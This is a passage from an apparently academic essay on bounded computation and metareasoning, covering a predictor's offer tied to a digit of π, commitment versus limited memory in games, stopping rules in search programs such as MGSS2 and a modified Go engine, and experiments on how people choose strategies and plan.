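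Further computation can also harm an agent when someone else relies on a prediction of what it will do. Suppose a reliable predictor makes an offer based on a digit of π that takes an hour to compute. If the digit is 0, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If the digit is 1, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been 0.

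Before the agent computes the digit, a policy of paying when asked is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Now suppose the agent computes the digit first and finds a 0. Paying would lose $100, so it refuses. The predictor foresees that an agent of this kind refuses, so the agent gets nothing when the digit is 1. A logical inductor that keeps running will eventually learn the digit, and an agent that acts on the inductor's latest prices will refuse to pay.

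Abram Demski has proposed that the agent run the logical inductor only briefly before choosing its policy. The policy specifies how to use the results of longer computation. In this example, the agent would choose a policy of paying, because the digit still looks like a coin toss. It could later compute the digit and use it for ordinary bets, in which nobody's prediction of its choice affects the payoff.

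It is hard to know how long the agent should think first. Its probabilities may be useless if it stops too early, since a logical inductor can set any prices for a finite number of days, but if it thinks too long, it already knows the digit. The right time also depends on the question. An agent may need a day of thought to understand the predictor's offer, but by then it will have computed a digit that takes an hour.

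### Is the gain due to weakness or to commitment?

A shopkeeper whose safe has a time lock can't open it for a robber, so a robber who knows this has little reason to threaten her. She benefits from being unable to open the safe because the lock is a visible commitment. Many people would explain the gains from limited computation in the same way, as benefits of commitment rather than of being worse at computing.

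The prisoner's dilemma largely supports them. In the ten-round game, a player who secretly has a tenth state gets 21 points against tit for tat instead of 20. So a player does best when it has the extra state and the other player believes it doesn't. Unlimited players can also get 20 points each if they can read each other's programs. They only need to use the same program, one that cooperates in every round with an exact copy of itself and defects against everyone else.

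One could reply that nobody in Neyman's theorem commits to a strategy, since each player freely chooses the best automaton within the limit. The limit does commit the players in a looser sense, because it prevents them from remembering the cards and counting the cycles at the same time. But if every inability counts as a commitment, the objection becomes an explanation of how weakness helps.

A designer who can make her program readable to the other players can get the same gain without restricting its memory, and a restriction would make the program worse at everything else. If the others can't inspect or understand the program, a visible memory limit might be the next best option, since the size of a memory chip can be easier to check than what a program will do.

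The predictor's offer is harder to explain by commitment alone. An agent with unlimited speed knows the digit from the start. If the digit is 0, it never has a reason to commit to paying, because it already knows that it would lose $100. A slower agent doesn't know the digit at first, so the policy looks good and the agent has a reason to commit, which preserves the gain. Its designer could build in the policy instead, but she would need a reason too, and the obvious one is that she doesn't know the digit either.

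In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, giving up omniscience lets us describe a rational agent without contradiction, though it doesn't earn the agent more than 1/2. An omniscient agent could also collect 1/2 by binding itself to the first option, but it would then know that the second option pays 1 and would be breaking the rule of ideal decision theory.

For games, a theorem would settle the question if it showed whether limited players can ever reach an equilibrium that is better for all of them than every equilibrium available to unlimited players who can commit to any program. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above they can't, because the unlimited players can cooperate in every round, and no other outcome is better for both. One game in which limited players did reach such an equilibrium would refute the claim that commitment explains every gain from limiting computation.

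In cases involving predictors, we could settle the question by finding a theory that gives an agent a good reason to pay even if it has always known the digit. The agent would then not need an early period of ignorance. A proof that no consistent theory can do this would show that some gains depend on not having finished the computation.

Researchers could test how much each factor matters by having programs play the same repeated game with small and large memories, and with and without the ability to read each other's code. If commitment is the whole explanation, a small memory should help only the programs that can't read each other's code.

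## How well do programs and people choose when to stop thinking?

More computing time can't harm an agent that decides alone, provided it stops at a sensible point. Researchers who test how well programs and people choose that point can rarely compare a stopping rule with the best possible one, because nobody can calculate the best rule for a game like Othello. Most tests instead compare the rule with a standard method, either by giving both the same amount of computation or by measuring how much each needs to play equally well.

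### Othello and route finding

The standard method in the early game tests was alpha-beta search. It looks a fixed number of moves ahead, assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, and skips branches that can't affect the result. Russell and Wefald's program, MGSS*, searches to no fixed depth. It decides what to explore and when to move using their one-step rule, which values each step as if it were the last. In 1989 it beat alpha-beta at Othello while exploring far fewer positions, although both programs used the same formula to judge a position.

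MGSS* examined all the replies to a position at once. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013, dating from 1990) described a version called MGSS2 that examines them one at a time, because a few replies are often enough to judge the position. The program has to allow for replies it hasn't seen. Suppose each has an independent 10% chance of being worse for the program than the worst reply found so far. The chance that at least one is worse is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, if ten remain, but only 10% if one remains. With ten remaining, the program should therefore rate the position well below what it has seen.

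| Depth of alpha-beta search | Wins for MGSS2 | Wins for alpha-beta | Positions MGSS2 examined | Positions alpha-beta examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

MGSS2 examined about one sixtieth as many positions as the deeper search. The number of wins is weaker evidence, since a player would win at least six out of eight games against an equally good opponent about 14% of the time. Russell called the results preliminary, and he had adjusted the penalty for time separately for each depth so that MGSS2 would play at least as well as alpha-beta.

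Counting positions also leaves out the work of estimating which ones are worth examining. Russell acknowledged that his formula for this was hard to evaluate during a game, and he used precomputed tables and an approximation to speed it up. MGSS2 could have compared less favourably if the programs had been measured by time instead.

Russell and Wefald applied the same idea to finding routes. Prasangsit's (1999) summary of their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing* explains how their program, DTA*, chooses where to search. Suppose the best route through the north seems to be 10 kilometres long and the best one through the south 12. Searching further along the northern routes can change the choice only if all of them prove longer than 12 kilometres. DTA* therefore starts with the northern route most likely to stay below 12, so that it can quickly detect when further search would be pointless.

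Russell and Wefald tried DTA* on robot route planning and on the 15-puzzle, a game of sliding numbered tiles into order. Farquhar's *Incremental Search Algorithms for On-Line Planning* (2004) later used sliding puzzles and grids to compare three parts of such a program: the part that estimates how good each move is from an unfinished search, the part that chooses what to explore next, and the part that decides when to stop.

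Better estimates of the moves helped most, while better exploration and better stopping helped less. Farquhar also found that the parts had to work well together. A good stopping rule may therefore add little to a program that misjudges its options, and some of MGSS2's advantage probably came from choosing well where to search.

### Choosing among simulated options

In 2012, Hay and colleagues tested stopping rules on a simpler problem. A program has to choose one of 25 options with unknown success rates and can simulate any of them first. They scored each rule by how far its choice fell short of the best option, plus a penalty for each simulation. Over 1,000 trials, the blinkered policy, which considers any number of further simulations of a single option, clearly did best. The one-step rule stopped improving as the penalty shrank, because it soon reached a point where no single result could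 change its choice.

One can calculate the loss exactly in the earlier choice between a guaranteed payment and an option with an unknown success rate. If the payment is 0.5, the one-step rule never leads to a second simulation, because a result that contradicted the first would only make the two options tie.

With a penalty of 0.01 per simulation, the one-step rule averages 0.573 and the best possible rule averages 0.577. With a penalty of 0.001, the one-step rule averages 0.582, while a program that always runs nine simulations averages 0.605. Running a fixed number of simulations can beat a rule based on the value of computation if that rule looks only one step ahead.

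In another test, Hay and colleagues compared UCB1, the bandit method on which UCT is based, with methods that estimate how much further simulations could improve the choice. They gave each method the same budget, between 200 and 2,000 simulations, and ran 10,000 trials. UCB1 was always considerably worse. Each method had to use its whole budget, so the difference came entirely from choosing what to simulate.

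They then modified Pachi, a strong Go program, and had two versions play each other on a small 9 × 9 board. One version used UCT throughout. The other used estimates of value to decide which of its next moves to simulate, and used UCT for the rest of each simulated game. When the highest estimate fell below a threshold, it made its move and saved the remaining simulations for later in the game. The UCT version could also save simulations, but it kept its original stopping rule.

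With 10,000 simulations per move and a threshold of 10^-6, the value-based version won 64% of its games. Each match was run 1,000 times, so the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. Stopping early helped most with intermediate budgets. With a small budget it led to poorly chosen moves, and with a large one the saved simulations were of little use.

Hay and colleagues found the threshold by trial and error, and they left out Pachi's more advanced features so they wouldn't obscure the comparison. Go programs based on neural networks have since become far stronger. The result is still good evidence that the value-based method used a given budget better than UCT did, but it doesn't show how close either method came to using it optimally.

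Some programs choose computations by how much information they provide, which is easier to calculate than how much they improve the decision. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that this can lead to arbitrarily bad choices. For example, suppose a program knows that one of two options is worth 0.500 and the other 0.501, but not which is which. Finding out provides one bit of information and improves its choice by 0.0005 on average. A third option has a 1% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing. Checking it provides only 0.08 bits but improves the choice by about 0.005 on average, ten times as much.

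### How people choose a strategy

People can't count their mental operations, but psychologists can observe which strategy a person uses and how long it takes. *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) describes earlier experiments by Payne, Bettman and Johnson in which people used quick rules under time pressure and more accurate ones otherwise. When a few outcomes were much more probable than the rest, people concentrated on those.

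Lieder and Griffiths explain such shifts by assuming that people learn to predict each strategy's payoff and how long it will take, then use the one with the highest expected payoff after subtracting a penalty proportional to its time. Suppose a quick rule takes 5 seconds and earns 70% of the available points on average, while a careful method takes 20 seconds and earns 90%.

| Points available | Cost per second | Quick rule | Careful method |
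|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 11.5 | 8.0 |

The case for using the careful method over the quick rule gets stronger as the stakes rise and weaker as delay does more harm. In experiments on risky choices, people did use simple rules more often when little was at stake, and spent more time and effort when the stakes were high.

Rival accounts require less of people. In some, people only learn which strategy works best on average in a given environment. This explains the results of an experiment by Rieskamp and Otto in which people repeatedly chose between investments. When a single attribute determined which investment was better, they learned within minutes to ignore the others, and when none did, they learned to combine several.

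Sorting a list is a better way to tell these theories apart, because the best strategy differs from one list to the next. For a list of 1,000 items, a common method called insertion sort needs about 1,000 comparisons if the list is already nearly in order, but about 250,000 if it is thoroughly shuffled. Merge sort, another common method, needs about 5,000 for the ordered list and 10,000 for the shuffled one. Someone who has learned only which method is better on average will use the slower one for some lists.

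Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues (2014) found that people quickly learned to choose between sorting strategies in a way that fitted the cost–benefit model and contradicted the earlier theories. The model also chose sorting algorithms for computers better than existing methods did. Lieder and Griffiths (2017) report four new experiments that confirmed predictions specific to their model.

These results show that people adapt, but not that they adapt perfectly. One comparison with resource-rational heuristics suggested that, after accounting for the effort of thinking, people's decisions were on average at most 88% as good as they could have been. This figure, too, depends on how much effort the researchers assumed thinking takes.

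### When each look ahead has a price

Choices of strategy reveal little about the individual steps of thought, so researchers designed an on-screen task that lets them observe planning. Participants have to choose a path through a map whose rewards are hidden, and they can click on a location to see its reward. Each click corresponds to one step of planning, and the researcher can charge a fee for it.

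*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, a 2025 paper on theories of metacognition for language models, describes the underlying model, in which the planner builds a tree of possible future locations. Each operation reveals the reward at one location and lets the planner inspect the locations after it.

The best order in which to look depends on where the large rewards are. Suppose there are two routes. The first stretch of each adds or subtracts 2 points with equal probability, and the last stretch adds or subtracts 20. The planner may inspect either stretch first and loses 3 points for each look.

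If she looks at the end of one route and finds +20, she takes that route. If she finds −20, she takes the other, which is worth 0 on average. The look therefore gains 10 points on average, or 7 after the 3-point deduction for looking. Looking at a first stretch would gain only 1 point, less than the deduction. Once she has seen one ending, no further look would gain as much as 3 points, so she should stop. If the large rewards were on the first stretches instead, she should look there.

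*A resource-rational analysis of human planning* reports two experiments of this kind. The strategy that is best when each step carries a penalty predicted people's planning more accurately than earlier models did. It also captured how their planning changed with the structure of the map.

Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, designed six environments in which the best strategy resembled different standard search methods. In some it was best to start with the most promising path, and in others to follow one path to its end, compare all the paths level by level, or work backwards from the goal. People's behaviour matched the method that suited each environment.

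The optimal model broadly fitted people's planning, while no single heuristic fitted it as a whole. But Callaway and colleagues also found that people departed systematically from the optimal model. They suggest that as yet unidentified mental limits might be the cause. That may be true, but the same explanation could be given for any departures.

### Can a researcher buy a good fit?

The main objection to this evidence is that researchers often choose the value of time and the list of possible computations themselves. Halpern and Pass's explanations of bias faced the same objection. Suppose successive seconds of thinking gain 50, 25, 12, 6 and 3 points, as they did for the route planner. Stopping after two seconds is optimal for someone who values each second of her time at between 12 and 25 points, and stopping after four is optimal if she values it at between 3 and 6. A researcher who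 can choose this value afterwards can therefore explain any stopping time as optimal.

Planning that looks poor is even easier to explain as optimal when a model includes more detailed costs. Felso's dissertation on individual differences in planning investigated whether such planning could be optimal given the costs a person experiences. Its model includes several kinds of cost, such as one for looking further into the future, and it explained people's planning better than simpler models did.

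In the example with two routes, someone who looks only at a first stretch is right to do so if she loses 0.5 points for looking at a first stretch and 12 for looking at an ending, even though she seems to be making a mistake. People may well find it harder to think further ahead.

Independent evidence of such costs is hard to find, though. Some theories attribute mental limits to the brain's energy supply, but Musslick and Masís report that meta-analyses have not supported them. They also discuss the possibility that mental fatigue reflects the value of other things a person could be doing. If so, the cost of thinking varies between people and during an experiment, which makes it hard to tell whether a researcher who adjusts it is describing a real difference or just choosing a convenient value.

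The best reply is to estimate the cost from one situation and use it to predict behaviour in another. Suppose the stakes double for the person who stopped after two seconds, so that successive seconds now gain 100, 50, 24, 12 and 6 points. Her earlier behaviour implied a cost between 12 and 25 points per second, and nearly every cost in that range predicts that she will now stop after three seconds. If she stops after one instead, her cost would have to be between 50 and 100, which is outside the earlier range, so the model has failed.

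It is also harder to match what people examine than when they stop by adjusting the assumed penalty for each look. In the two-route example, looking at one ending and then stopping is the best plan for any penalty between 1 and 10 points per look, so a researcher whose estimate was wrong by a factor of three could still make the right prediction. The different search orders that Callaway and colleagues found are therefore stronger evidence than a good fit to the number of clicks. This holds only if the penalty is the same for every look, an assumption that Felso's model drops.

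The objection is weaker against the tests on programs. Russell and Hay's group each tuned a cost, but they used it as a setting and didn't claim that it measured anything real. They judged each program by whether it won games and how much computation it used. Tuning can still exaggerate a result if the researcher picks the setting that did best in a set of games and reports how it did in those same games, so a fair test uses new games.

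Tuisov's distinction between penalizing computation and fixing its budget applies here too. If every method gets 2,000 simulations, the researcher can say which made the best choice without deciding how heavily to penalize each simulation. This objection therefore doesn't apply to Hay and colleagues' results with 25 options and fixed budgets.

Language models that reason before they answer could be tested in the same way. A researcher can count the tokens (pieces of text) that a model generates and cut its reasoning off at different lengths to see how its accuracy changes. If accuracy falls beyond some length, the model should stop there even if it has no need to save tokens. A stopping rule is useful if it achieves higher accuracy than stopping at the best fixed length, with the same average number of tokens.

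Suppose a model needs 100 tokens to answer half the questions correctly and 900 to answer the other half. With a fixed limit of 500 tokens, it gets only the easy half right. If it stopped as soon as it had found the answer, it would get all of them right and still use 500 tokens on average. But it would have to recognise a correct answer, which can be as hard as finding one.

### What the evidence means for the competing views

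The evidence doesn't suggest that agents judge whether each thought is worth the effort as they go. Lieder and Griffiths point out that fully working out which strategy is worth using would usually take longer than just using the most accurate one. In their model, people rely on quick predictions learned from experience. The programs took similar shortcuts, using precomputed tables, approximations and thresholds found by trial.

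The value of computation is still useful. The Go program roughly estimated it for each possible move, and that was enough to beat a method that ignored the difference between simulating a move and making it. The formula seems to work best as a source of simple rules that designers then test.

People who want to judge whole programs recommend this kind of testing, in which the researchers compared complete programs on the same problems and kept the settings that did best. But none of the game results shows that a program was the best its machine could run. A program could fall far short of the best one, as the one-step rule does when simulations take little computation.

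Supporters of simple rules can cite the threshold of 10^-6 as an example of their approach, since nobody derived it from a theory of optimal Go. The planning experiments are harder for them to account for, because no single heuristic explained people's behaviour. Supporters need to explain why people use different heuristics on different maps, which the optimal model predicted from the structure of the maps.

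People may try several heuristics and keep those that pay off. An experiment could test this by letting people practice on some maps, then giving them a new map that has to be inspected in a different order, without feedback. People who had only learned which heuristic paid off in practice would keep using it, but people who could predict from the new map's features how well each strategy would do would switch on their first attempt.
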